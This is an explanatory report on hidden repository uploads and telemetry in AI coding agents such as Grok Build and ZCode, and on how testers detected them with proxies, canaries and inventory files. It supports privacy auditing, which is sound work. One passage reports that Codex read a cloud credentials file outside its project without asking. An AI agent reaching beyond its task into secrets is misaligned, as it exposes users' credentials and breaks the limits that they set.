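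Other users' reports suggest that some uploads may have contained much more personal data than a test project would. wetlink found 339 queued repository uploads in the client's log, from four folders, including one session in which the folder was the user's entire home directory. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported a similar session in which the client uploaded SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photographs. These accounts are weaker evidence than the recordings, since a queue entry shows that the client prepared an upload, not that the upload finished. The behaviour seems to have been unusual among coding agents, as cereblab's comparison found no repository bundles from Claude Code or Codex.

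### What the recording did not prove

The proxy could not record what happened inside xAI's server. cereblab wrote that the captures do not show that xAI trained on the code. They also can't show whether staff read it or how long xAI kept it. The recordings directly established only that xAI received the repositories. The server's replies and the named storage area were strong evidence that xAI also stored them, and xAI later confirmed that it had retained coding data.

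cereblab also did not test whether the client uploads files that a developer has told Git to ignore, which is where careful developers keep their secrets. A Git bundle contains only what someone has committed, so an ignored file that was never committed would stay out of it. That does not settle what happens to such a file when the agent reads it. Nor did the fake secrets look much like real access keys, so the test can't exclude a filter that recognises the formats of particular companies' keys.

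Cereblab showed that the Grok Build client sent secrets unredacted, so xAI's servers received them in readable form. Some accounts overstated this finding. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, complains that Grok Build sent secrets unencrypted. But every connection uses TLS, according to xAI's documentation, and cereblab needed a trusted certificate to read the traffic.

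Early on, cereblab watched the Grok process with nettop, a macOS tool that shows how much data each running program sends. The reading was under 1 MB, so cereblab concluded that the large uploads were failing and that the client was deleting them locally. This was wrong, and cereblab later withdrew it. The client handed its uploads to a separate background process, which the reading for the main process left out. The client also sent some large uploads straight to Google's servers, so a tester who watched only xAI's addresses would have missed them too. The proxy caught both because cereblab had routed all of the client's traffic through it.

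The folder where Grok Build queues its uploads can lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that files were sent when they weren't. Files disappear from it after a successful upload, but also when the client gives up on sending them. cereblab retracted an earlier draft that had relied on the emptying queue, and based the final claims only on requests that the proxy had recorded and the server had accepted.

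### xAI's response

The analysis came out on 12 July 2026, and by the next day the uploads had stopped on cereblab's machine, although cereblab had not installed an update. xAI had changed a setting on its own servers, and the settings the client downloaded now included `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`.

xAI answered its critics on X. As The Hacker News reported, the company wrote that it never stores code or session data for enterprise teams with ZDR and that use through an API key respects ZDR as well. Other users could type `/privacy` in the client to turn off retention and delete what it had already synced. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded, a pledge that outsiders had no way to check. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that the number of affected users and the versions involved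 remained unknown.

cereblab recorded the traffic again with `/privacy` in use and found that the command changes what xAI retains, not what the client sends. Grok Build therefore had separate controls for training, retention and transmission. "Improve the model" governed training, `/privacy` governed retention, and a consumer who used both would still have been sending the repository to xAI for as long as the server's setting allowed it.

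On 15 July xAI made a fuller statement, which Willison quotes: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." That statement and cereblab's test can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the client also reads a configuration file on the user's machine. wetlink found that a line in that file, `disable_codebase_upload = true`, blocked the repository upload even when other settings tried to force it on. xAI's statement would hold for a user who had found and set that line. A user who turned off "Improve the model" had opted out of training, but could reasonably have expected that to stop a hidden upload too.

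In the same statement, xAI conceded that retention had been on by default during the beta for anyone without ZDR. The company said it had switched this off for all users from 12 July. It did not publish a security advisory, and CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reported that the company had not said whether it would notify the people affected.

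Musk came closest to an explanation when he wrote that retaining some data helps with debugging. Gergely finds this unconvincing because fixing bugs does not require a project's full history or its passwords. There is some support for Musk's account in wetlink's logs, where the client queues copies of the project from before and after each turn. An engineer investigating a bad edit would want both copies. But the two copies would also make a good training example, so the design of the upload does not reveal its purpose. Debugging also would not explain why xAI left the upload out of a six-phase description of its data handling.

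xAI released the client's source code on the day of its statement. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents this as a way to make the tool more robust and does not mention the uploads. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code, published in a single batch with no record of earlier changes, so nobody can use it to learn when the upload feature arrived or who approved it. Parts of the upload code were still there. One function that used to send the session archive now simply returns an error.

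Reading published code helps users understand the program on their machine only if that program was built from it. The installed program carries an identifier for the source version it was built from. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), an independent analysis of the release, found that the identifier in the official version 0.2.102 does not exist in the public repository. The analysis does not treat this as a sign of tampering, and a company may well build its releases from an internal copy. Still, a user who wants to run the code that outsiders have read would have to compile it, and then check later updates in the same way.

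xAI's public documentation has since become more explicit. On 28 July, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records, the company added a section on Grok Build to its security page. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Security*, last updated on 10 October, describes a screen that asks users to let the company retain data to improve the product and the model, along with settings to change that choice. It is a clear improvement on a hidden default. It is also entirely about retention, and the section has nothing on whether the client may send a repository in the first place.

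### What six clean runs show

On 13 July cereblab ran the unchanged version 0.2.93 six more times and recorded no uploads on the storage channel. A short calculation shows how much can be learned from six runs without an upload.

Suppose that the client uploads the repository with probability p in each run, and that one run has no influence on another. The chance that a single run is clean is then 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean streak unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which the chance is exactly 5%:

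(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six runs, the sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.607, and p is about 0.39. With 95% confidence, then, the client was uploading in no more than about 39% of runs. That is a loose limit. A client that still uploaded in one run out of three would produce six clean runs about 9% of the time. To get the limit much lower, a tester needs many more runs:

| Clean runs in a row | Highest upload rate still plausible |
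|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The six runs are much better evidence for the narrower claim that something had changed. In the days before, cereblab had seen uploads at four repository sizes and from two real projects. Six runs without an upload would have had a 1 in 64 chance if the client had still been uploading half the time, and a one in a million chance if it had been uploading nine times in ten. The earlier captures also show that the equipment worked, and cereblab was using the same version of the client, so another storage upload of the same kind should have appeared in the log.

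The calculation's weak point is its assumption that runs are independent. All six runs used the same client on the same day, and a single setting on xAI's server could determine the outcome of every one. If that setting was off, the upload rate was zero, and a seventh run would not have uploaded anything either. If xAI turned it on the next morning, every run might upload. Running the test 299 times in one afternoon without an upload would put a 1% upper limit on the upload rate for that afternoon, but not for the following week.

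The setting itself is therefore better evidence of the shutoff. cereblab saw its value change in the server's reply at the same time as the uploads stopped, which explains the runs without uploads. The developer Peter Dedene reported the same value for his account, and wetlink found that session uploads had been switched off remotely on a third account. According to Gergely, Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division who had been following the upload feature independently, also traced the sudden stop to a remote setting. xAI then said publicly that it had changed its default. Together, these reports make it very likely that the shutoff was real and reached well beyond one account, though xAI has not confirmed that it covers everyone.

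### Why a server-side flag dates the result

A setting of this kind is called a server-side flag. The client contains a feature, and the settings it downloads determine whether that feature runs. Flags let software companies try a feature on a small share of users, or switch off a faulty one without waiting for everyone to update. Here, changing the flag ended the uploads within about a day of the analysis, even for people still running the old version.

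The same arrangement lets the provider switch the feature back on just as quietly. The Hacker News describes a separate analysis of version 0.2.99 that found the upload code still in the program, disabled only by the flag. A provider can also set the flag differently for different accounts, countries or subscription levels, so a clean result from one tester's account may not apply to another's. Testing can reliably show whether a flagged feature is off at the time, but it gives very little indication of whether the feature will stay off.

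Such a result is more useful if the tester records the date, the client's version and hash, the account type and the settings the server returned, because anyone who repeats the test later can see which of these has changed. cereblab published nearly all of these details, which made a change on xAI's side easy to recognise.

Users who don't want to rely on a dated result can set the switch on their own machine. wetlink worked out that Grok Build gives priority to settings in the environment it is launched from, then to the configuration file, then to xAI's remote flags, so a local setting should still apply if xAI changes something on the server. wetlink had first reported that the client ignored some of these settings, but corrected this after noticing that other settings already on the test machine were overriding them. xAI's June documentation also describes a file of pinned settings for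 companies, which neither employees nor remote settings can override. An administrator could have used it to turn telemetry off before the case.

Local settings work only as long as the client obeys them, and Grok Build updates automatically. A new version could rename a setting or add another upload that the setting doesn't cover. To check for such changes, wetlink published a script that repeats the canary test after each update. The script reports a failure if it can't observe what the client did, so that a broken test isn't mistaken for a clean result.

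## How the ZCode uploads were found despite encryption

cereblab could open the repository that Grok Build sent because TLS was its only protection. Once the proxy had taken the TLS off, an ordinary Git bundle remained. But a client can also encrypt a file itself before sending it. The proxy then still logs the address, the time, the size and the server's reply, but the tester can't read the contents, and a search for a canary finds nothing even when the canary is inside.

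In September 2026, a developer who writes as ferstar found that ZCode, the desktop coding agent of the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was packing whole projects, including their Git history. ZCode encrypted them so that neither he nor the program could open the result. He worked this out mainly from traces on his computer.

### What encryption leaves behind

Before a client sends a project, it has to choose and pack the files, and it often writes the package to disk, where the user can find it. Programs also keep logs and records of unfinished jobs. While a program runs, the operating system can list the servers it is connected to. Its code must also be on the machine for the program to run.

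These traces support different claims. Code shows what a program can do, though a server-side flag may keep a feature from running. A job record shows what the program tried to do. A list of connections shows which servers it connected to, but not what it sent them. Evidence that data arrived has to come from the server, usually as a reply that the client logged.

### The archive that stayed on the laptop

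ferstar was a paying customer, and the evening before his discovery he had recommended ZCode in a technical chat group, according to 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026). He was clearing space on a laptop with a 256 GB disk when he noticed that ZCode's folder took up more than 700 MB. As ferstar (2026) recounts in *Inside ZCode*, a subfolder called `checkpoints` contained an encrypted file of 313 MB.

Next to it was a small readable file that ZCode used to track the upload. It listed the path of a commercial project ferstar was working on, the size of the packed contents (345 MB), the label "baseline", which he reads as a full snapshot, and a failure count of 564. The project took up 10 GB on disk. ZCode had packed all of it except `node_modules`, the folder for downloaded third-party code, and a few other folders.

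ferstar deleted the archive. About half an hour later, ZCode had built a new one, and the count of failed uploads stood at 565. 虎嗅网's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) reports that his router logs confirmed the archive had not left his local network, and attributes the failures partly to the file's size.

The summary line of Stan's *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026) wrongly says that ZCode uploaded the 313 MB snapshot. The article itself describes an archive still waiting to be uploaded.

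### A key that locks another key

ZCode's logs gave no upload addresses, so ferstar unpacked the program's code and reconstructed the upload procedure from it. The client first asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with a destination, temporary credentials, a maximum size and a public key. Data encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key, which Z.ai kept on its own servers.

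The client then compresses the project into one archive, generates a random one-time key and encrypts the archive with it. It encrypts the one-time key with the server's public key and stores the encrypted key with the archive. This method is called envelope encryption, and it is widely used because one-time keys of this type encrypt large files faster than public keys do. The client has the one-time key only while it is packing the archive. Afterwards only the encrypted copy is left, so the client can't open its own archive. ferstar tried every private key on his machine, and none worked.

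Finally, the client sends the archive directly to Alibaba's cloud storage, which notifies Z.ai when it arrives. On ferstar's machine, the running program had open connections to Z.ai's server and two Alibaba storage nodes, which is consistent with this account. Anyone who watched only Z.ai's addresses would have missed the uploads, as with the large files that Grok Build sent directly to Google.

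A tester could in principle have used a proxy to get around the encryption. The public key arrives over the network, so if the client doesn't check where it came from, the tester could replace it with one whose private key they hold. ferstar didn't need to do this, because ZCode had also saved an unencrypted list of what it packed.

### What ZCode packed

The inventory listed 42,411 files. Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* reproduces ferstar's breakdown by size:

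| Contents | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Git's cache of large files (`.git/lfs`) | 196.1 MB | 56.8% |
| Git's stored history (`.git/objects`) | 102.2 MB | 29.6% |
| Git's record of local operations (`.git/logs`) | 0.6 MB | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | 46.2 MB | 13.4% |

The rows add up to 345 MB, the size in the upload record, so the inventory almost certainly describes the archive that was never uploaded. The Git folders make up 86.6% of the archive, a figure many reports repeated, but they contain more than commit history. A cache of large files, such as images and other binary assets, takes up more than half of the archive. The commit history takes up less than a third, though it is still more than twice the size of the current code.

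Size is a poor measure of how sensitive the contents are. A deleted password that remains in the Git history takes up only a few bytes. Git's folders can also contain the names of unpublished branches, the addresses of a company's internal servers, and a record of work the developer has since undone.

The client produced the inventory itself, and without the private key nobody outside Z.ai can confirm that the archive matches it. Anyone who has the listed files could check this roughly by compressing them in the same way and seeing whether the result is about 313 MB, because ZCode's encryption leaves a file's length almost unchanged.

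ZCode did this packing without any request from the user. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) describes two triggers in the code. One ran before each prompt, and the other ran as part of an update to Repo Wiki, a feature that writes a guide to a codebase. The logs from one of ferstar's sessions recorded 62 captures. The component responsible started with the program and required only that the user had logged in.

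### What reached the server

One of ferstar's snapshots, from a small public repository of 538 files, did get through. ZCode's local record marked it as received by the server. The encrypted archive was only about 15 KB, less than 30 bytes per file, so it can't have carried much. The upload is good evidence that the channel worked, but it provides no evidence that a large private history was sent.

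Outsiders have to rely on other users to learn about the uploads. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes a complaint in Z.ai's public feedback repository and the records of a developer who maintains ZCode WebUI, a community add-on. Stan mentions the blogger Feng Ruohang. Smith's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (2026) reports that a company called Chengming Technology also made a complaint, which it later withdrew.

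| Who reported it | What they reported | Did data reach the server? |
|---|---|---|
| ferstar, commercial project | 313 MB archive, 564 failed attempts | No |
| ferstar, public repository | Archive of about 15 KB, marked as received | Yes |
| User on Z.ai's feedback page | Snapshots with full Git folders, accepted while the indexing switch was off | Yes, by the user's account |
| ZCode WebUI maintainer | 12 workspaces, with 10 uploads confirmed by the server and two files, 177 MiB in total, unconfirmed | Yes, by the maintainer's account |
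| Feng Ruohang | At least three files uploaded | Yes, by his account |
| Chengming Technology | Six workspaces, including passwords and staff data | Complaint withdrawn |

The WebUI maintainer's report is the most useful because it separates confirmed uploads from unconfirmed ones. The maintainer also found three readable inventories that listed Git pack files (compressed files in which Git stores history) as large as 63.9 MiB. Novaknown's summary does not link those inventories to the ten confirmed uploads.

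Chengming's complaint should carry no weight. The company, which had existed for only five months, sent Z.ai a formal letter, then retracted its claims, citing "wrong evidence" without explaining further. Press reports had spread the complaint widely, and 虎嗅网 was still describing the company's demands on 26 September, three days after Smith reported the retraction. The same article says that nearly 400 developers had joined groups to seek redress. That number reflects alarm rather than confirmed uploads, since many of them were trying to find out whether ZCode had uploaded anything of theirs.

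Z.ai confirmed that ZCode had uploaded repository data for some users. It has not said how many, which versions uploaded the data, or over what period.

### The policy, the documentation and the switches

In its privacy policy of 15 June, Z.ai said that it collected the text, files and code that users submit in conversations. Users could not have learned from this that the client might pack up a whole project with its history. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) compares the policy with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to give clear notice before they collect personal data and to collect no more than they need for their purpose. DoNews doubts that the uploads met either requirement. It adds that an employee who accepts a consumer policy has no authority to give away the employer's code.

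The documentation for Repo Wiki seemed to contradict what ferstar found. According to Novaknown, it said that users generate a wiki by clicking a button and that ".git directories never reach the Wiki model context". The second claim may well be true, but it covers only what the model reads, and the client could still send the Git folder to storage. By the evening of 18 September, according to DoNews, the documentation stated that the feature does not read Git files at all and sends only filtered code when it needs to. If that describes the version ferstar tested, it is hard to reconcile with his inventory.

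ZCode's settings had two switches that a user worried about uploads would have tried. ferstar compared both with the code of version 3.12.3 and found that neither stopped ZCode from packing and uploading snapshots. "Optimize Experience" controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the user's data, like the training switch in Grok Build. "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled only whether the server would index snapshots it had already received, though its name suggested that turning it off would stop the uploads. The complaint on Z.ai's feedback page supports the finding that uploads continued with this second switch off.

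ferstar's remedy was to lock the `checkpoints` folder, so that the operating system refuses to let ZCode write to it. This works because the client has to save an archive before sending it, and it holds only for as long as ZCode uses that folder.

### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai replied within hours of the story spreading. In its statement of 18 September, summarised in 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), Z.ai traced the uploads to a "codebase indexing" feature. The feature was meant to create an index on the user's machine for recovering sessions, rolling a project back to earlier versions, and Repo Wiki. Generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload of repository data, which Z.ai said it destroyed as soon as the page was ready. The feature was on by default after launch, which affected some users. Z.ai said it had fixed the problem, promised to publish the source code, and gave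 every user an extra reset of their weekly quota.

Coding tools commonly send code to a server to index it. Cursor, a rival tool, uploads every file when it first indexes a project and afterwards sends only what has changed, according to 虎嗅网. Z.ai's explanation doesn't account for the scale of ZCode's uploads. Generating a wiki about the current code doesn't obviously require a cache of old binary files or a log of undone operations, and it doesn't explain a capture before every prompt. DoNews noted the same day that Z.ai had not said exactly which files it uploaded, why they included Git history, or what triggered a snapshot. It added that immediate deletion after a page is generated doesn't explain an archive that the client kept trying to upload hundreds of times.

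Z.ai apologised again on 21 September, this time to all users. In the statement, which 杨 (2026) prints in full in *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源*, Z.ai thanks the developers who found the problem and promises rewards for future reports. It says it kept none of the code and never trained on it. It admits that there was a security problem, but not that its privacy policy or documentation failed to tell users about the uploads.

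### What the server's key proves

ferstar drew a strong conclusion from the encryption. If the snapshots had been for rollback or for moving work between devices, he argues, the key would be on the user's machine, as it is with Time Machine, Apple's backup program. A key that only the server can use has, in his view, a single purpose, which is to let the server read the code whenever it wants.

He is right that the design doesn't suit rollback. To restore a project from one of these snapshots, Z.ai's server would have had to decrypt it and send it back to the user's machine. Cursor keeps its checkpoints on the user's machine and saves only the files that the agent changed. The later fix also supports his point, because it stopped the uploads but kept ZCode's local checkpoints.

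But the key is weak evidence of what the uploads were for, because a careful engineer would choose the same scheme for a cloud wiki or for gathering training data. Encrypting data with the recipient's public key is the normal way to send something that only the recipient should read. ZCode sent its archives to storage run by Alibaba, and TLS protects data only until it arrives there. With the second layer of encryption, neither Alibaba nor anyone who broke into the storage could have read the code. Z.ai also had an ordinary reason to read it, since a model has to see code to write a guide to it.

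The encryption hid little from the owner, who already had every file and whose machine also held a readable inventory. It made the contents unreadable to anyone checking the traffic, and only Z.ai could open the uploads it received. Z.ai has not disclosed whether anyone there opened them, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

The breadth of the snapshots and the missing off switch are better grounds for suspicion than the key. They could mean that the company wanted more code than it admitted, or that a team reused a simple "pack everything" routine for several features without checking what it included. Nothing outsiders have been able to inspect shows which explanation is correct.

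### Version 3.14.0 and the source release

By 20 September Z.ai was offering version 3.14.0, and ferstar compared it with 3.12.3. In the newer version, the upload component no longer started with the program, and the code that requested credentials and then encrypted and sent snapshots was gone. The server address that used to hand out upload credentials now returned a "not found" error. When he ran the new client, he saw no scan of the whole project, no encrypted archive and no upload. Outside firms Z.ai had hired also reported that the upload path was gone.

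This is a firmer fix than xAI's first one for Grok Build, which only changed a server-side flag, because Z.ai would have to ship a new version to bring the feature back. The "not found" error stops uploads from clients that were never updated, since they can't upload without credentials, but it comes from Z.ai's server and Z.ai could reverse it. ferstar's comparison covers only the version he examined. Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* lists version 3.19.1 for 22 November, and someone would have to repeat the check on that version.

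Z.ai published ZCode's source code on 21 September under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. Stan reports that ferstar found only two commits in the public repository, so the development history was missing, as it was from xAI's release of Grok Build.

Anyone who kept an installed copy of version 3.12.3 can still unpack it and repeat ferstar's reading. Users who haven't deleted their `checkpoints` folder may also still have the inventories and upload records for their own projects.

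## Routine telemetry and what the settings turn off

Turning off training in Grok Build or ZCode did not stop the tool from uploading repositories, because each tool had separate controls for training and uploading. Other clients also have separate controls. A coding agent may have one switch for usage metrics, another for error reports, and others for surveys, bug reports and training.

Some settings change what the client sends. Turning off error reports, for example, stops those requests, which anyone with an intercepting proxy can confirm. A training setting usually changes only how the provider may use data that it receives either way. In *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, a 2025 study for the network-security company Chaser Systems, Pye opted in to training on OpenAI's website and recorded no change in Codex's traffic. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adds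 an `x-ghost-mode` header to its requests to show whether the user has chosen Privacy Mode. A tester can see the header's value change but has to rely on Cursor's account of what its servers do in response.

### A worked example: Claude Code

Anthropic gives each of Claude Code's side channels its own control. These are the defaults for someone who uses Anthropic's own service:

| What the client sends | Recipient | Default | Control |
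|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metrics | Anthropic | On | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | Sentry | On | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| Rating from a short survey about the session | Anthropic | Survey appears | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
| Session transcript, after the survey | Anthropic | Only if the user selects "Yes" | "Don't ask again" |
| Bug report with the full conversation | Anthropic | Only if the user runs `/feedback` | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
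| Host names of web pages it is about to fetch | Anthropic | On | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |

Suppose a developer on a personal plan sets `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to protect confidential code. This stops the metrics and the survey, but Anthropic says the metrics never included code or file paths, so the change doesn't protect the code. Claude Code also still sends a report to Sentry if it hits an error. If the developer then reports the problem with `/feedback`, the client sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including any code in it. Anthropic keeps that copy for five years, compared with 30 days for the ordinary session record when the account's model-improvement setting is off.

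A developer who had left the survey on and agreed to share the session would also have sent the transcript and the raw session log. Anthropic keeps these for up to six months and promises not to train on them. Before the upload, the client removes text that matches known access key formats. It sends source code and file contents unchanged, and a password with no recognisable format would probably be sent too.

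The developer could instead set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which turns off metrics, error reports, surveys and feedback together. The web check continues unless the developer turns it off separately, but it sends only the host name, not the full address or the page. The model-improvement setting is on Anthropic's website, and no variable on the developer's machine changes it. A developer could therefore set every variable in the table and still let Anthropic train on the code and keep it for five years.

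The defaults also depend on who hosts the model. When a company runs Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Claude Code leaves metrics, error reports and bug reports off by default, but the survey stays on. Since version 2.1.126, metrics are on by default on those clouds if the platform that runs Claude Code sets a particular variable.

### Codex and Gemini's command-line tool

Codex also sends usage metrics by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists more than 90 of them, mostly counts and durations, such as how long a model request took or how often a tool failed. A few describe the user's set-up, including whether the folder is a Git repository and which settings differ from the defaults. OpenAI says the metrics contain no personally identifiable information and record which tool ran but not the command it carried out. An `analytics` setting turns them off. Users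 could miss that the metrics are on, because OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes the setting's default only as "the client default applies".

Bug reports have a separate setting. According to OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry*, Codex sends a report only when the user runs `/feedback` and confirms, and the user can attach up to about 4 MiB of session logs.

The word "telemetry" causes confusion because companies also use it for data they collect about their own staff's use of a tool. Both Codex and Claude Code can export logs to a monitoring system that the customer runs, using an open standard called OpenTelemetry. This export is off until the customer sets it up. *Codex Telemetry* says that "exporters are disabled and nothing is sent", which readers could take to mean that OpenAI receives nothing, but OpenAI's own metrics are independent of the export. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains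 that the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` starts the customer's export in Claude Code. It is not the opposite of `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`.

Outside firms often handle this data. Zed, which makes a code editor, uses Sentry, and cereblab recorded Grok Build sending events to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Codex uses the analytics service Statsig by default, according to *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026). The address in a traffic log does not always identify the recipient. In August 2025 Anthropic named Statsig as the recipient of Claude Code's metrics, but in Pye's recordings from that month they went to `statsig.anthropic.com`, an Anthropic domain. By May 2026 Anthropic said the metrics went to Anthropic itself.

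The terms for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, depend on how the user signs in, but every user can opt out of what Google's *Gemini CLI* calls usage statistics. On the free tier, according to a reply to toni_petrov in *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google collects prompts, related code, the model's output, code edits, feature usage and feedback, and uses them to improve its products, including its machine-learning technology. Someone who opts out of "usage statistics" could easily believe that the choice covers all of this data.

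### Seven agents behind a proxy

Pye tested seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Parts of some editors, such as the extension marketplace or the agent itself, ignored the proxy setting, so an ordinary proxy would have missed their traffic. Pye therefore ran each client in a sandbox whose only route to the internet passed through the proxy. This setup, called a transparent proxy, only requires the client to trust the proxy's certificate.

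Pye gave every agent the same tasks on a small Flappy Bird game. Each had to explore the code, complete a line in two files, add a leaderboard that used a local database, commit the result, upload a test report to a public website, and read a file of Amazon cloud credentials outside the project. Where the tool allowed it, Pye ran the tasks with telemetry off, on, and on but with its addresses blocked.

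| Client | Telemetry on | Telemetry off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1.0.85 | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | None reported |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.103.1 | 262 requests | Some requests continued |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | 8 requests | None reported |
| Junie (JetBrains) | 6 requests | None reported |
| Zed 0.201.6 | About 5 requests | One request if the user opts out during set-up |
| Codex 0.9.0 | None found | No switch found |
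| Cursor 1.5.9 | Many, spread over four host names | No switch found |

The number of requests doesn't reliably show how much data a tool sends. Junie saved up events and sent them in batches, some larger than 20 KB, while Claude Code sent most events separately. Pye prints one Claude Code event, which records that the agent listed a folder's contents in six milliseconds. The event contains no code or file path, as Anthropic promised, but it includes the operating system, the subscription type, and identifiers for the account and organisation, so it isn't anonymous. Some of Cursor's telemetry did contain file paths, including one that began with the user's home folder.

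GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, did worst among the tools with a telemetry switch. Pye set VS Code's telemetry level to "off" before starting, but requests still went to three telemetry addresses. Those to GitHub had no content, but their headers included a client identifier and version numbers. Requests to the third address, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, seemed unaffected by the setting, though Pye found little in them beyond basic system information. The data was small, but Microsoft could have used it to tell that a particular installation was in use.

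In Cursor, Pye found no telemetry control, only Privacy Mode, which is mainly about training. Cursor started new accounts in its data-sharing mode and gave users 24 hours to change this before it began training on their data. Telemetry looked the same in both modes, and so did a background service that uploaded project files, first in full and then as changes. Gergely describes Cursor as indexing code on the user's machine, sending only embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the code's meaning) and storing none of the code on its server. But one request Pye captured contains the readable text of a source file, which contradicts the claim that Cursor sends only embeddings. The recording doesn't show whether Cursor stored the file. Much of Cursor's other traffic was in a binary format that Pye's scripts read badly, so the account of Cursor is the least complete of the seven.

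Blocking the telemetry addresses did not interfere with any of the agents Pye tried it on, although some responded oddly. Gemini CLI, for example, kept retrying, and the telemetry it tried to send grew about 150-fold, to nearly twice the volume of its model traffic. Pye did not run this test on Cursor because it sends much of its telemetry to the same host names as its prompts, so a firewall that filters by name could not block that telemetry without also blocking the prompts.

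An agent that reads a credentials file also sends its contents to the provider, and no telemetry switch covers this risk. In the credentials task, Codex, running in a mode that asks for little approval, read the file without asking. Claude Code and Cursor read it after one confirmation, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refused.

Pye reports only one run for most combinations of tool and setting, and did not use canaries to check whether files were sent without the agent opening them. Chaser Systems sells a firewall that filters outgoing traffic, so it would benefit commercially from Pye's advice that organisations control telemetry at the network, though the advice is sensible given how Copilot behaved. The results are more than a year old. Pye found no telemetry in Codex in 2025, but it now sends metrics by default.

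### Looking for hidden uploads in other tools

For *Unveiling Trae*, the security firm Unit 221B recorded traffic in March 2025 from Trae, a free code editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Trae contacted at least five ByteDance domains and sent telemetry even when nobody was using it. The firm estimated that this happened about every 30 seconds, but the log in its report shows five transmissions in four minutes, closer to one a minute. Trae also sent a machine identifier that stayed the same after a reinstallation because it was derived from the computer's hardware. The equivalent identifier in JetBrains' software changed when Pye reinstalled the program.

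Unit 221B found the full text of open files passing between Trae's components on the user's machine. It could not tell whether any of that text went to ByteDance, because the outgoing telemetry was compressed or encrypted. Editors commonly pass open files to a helper program that suggests completions, so the local traffic alone is weak evidence of an upload. Like Cursor and Copilot, Trae also sent data to a Microsoft telemetry address, probably because it is built on Microsoft's VS Code.

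After the Grok Build case, developers wanted to know whether other agents were also sending repositories. cereblab's comparison found no repository bundles from Claude Code or Codex. It also included Gemini CLI, which, according to The Hacker News, sent none while idle but ran out of quota before finishing a realistic task. The Gemini result therefore shows little about what the tool sends in normal use.

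*Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reports a later comparison by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. In October 2026 the site ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI three times each, with the kind of no-read prompt cereblab had used and with canaries in four places. It detected no canary and no sign of a Git bundle in any request. The site lists Claude Opus 5 as its judge, and Anthropic makes both that model and Claude Code.

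Three clean runs of a program rule out only upload rates above about 63%, by the same calculation that gave a limit of 39% for six clean runs of Grok Build. Pooling the nine runs would lower the limit to about 28%, but only if three programs from three companies had the same upload rate, and there's no reason to think they do. The Stochastic Parrot also used one prompt on one machine with default settings. Its search for canaries and bundles would miss an archive that the client had encrypted, as ZCode did. Request sizes partly make up for this, because they would have revealed an upload of a large project, though they might not have revealed a small encrypted one. The only large request outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of Codex metrics, which contained metric names and no file contents.

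### Apps built on other companies' models

Many products send prompts to models that another company runs. Pye chose an Anthropic model in JetBrains' agent, Junie, but the client sent every prompt to JetBrains' server, and some requests specified a small OpenAI model that summarised the agent's steps. A user who picked the Anthropic model because of Anthropic's privacy terms would not have known about the OpenAI model.

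The same arrangement is common in phone apps for therapy and coaching, whose users disclose far more sensitive things than code. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies of 25 popular Android apps of this kind with the apps' behaviour. The researchers first used static analysis, which means examining an app's files without running it, to find the trackers that developers had built in. These are ready-made components from companies such as Google and Facebook for analytics, crash reports or advertising. They then used 20 of the apps on a real phone and recorded which servers each one contacted. The other five needed an access code from an employer or a healthcare provider.

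Georgiou and colleagues modified the apps to get around certificate pinning. They could read the traffic of eight apps, but only see where the traffic went for the other twelve. They used two language models to extract claims from the policies and checked the results against labels that two of the researchers had made by hand. The models disagreed with the hand labels in 7 of 240 cases, too few to affect the main findings.

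The 25 apps contained 127 trackers, and their policies named 19. The policies for 24 of the apps left out at least one. Talkie, an AI companion app with more than 10 million downloads, had 21 trackers, and its policy named none. Four apps told new users that their data was private or confidential but contained trackers that their policies did not mention.

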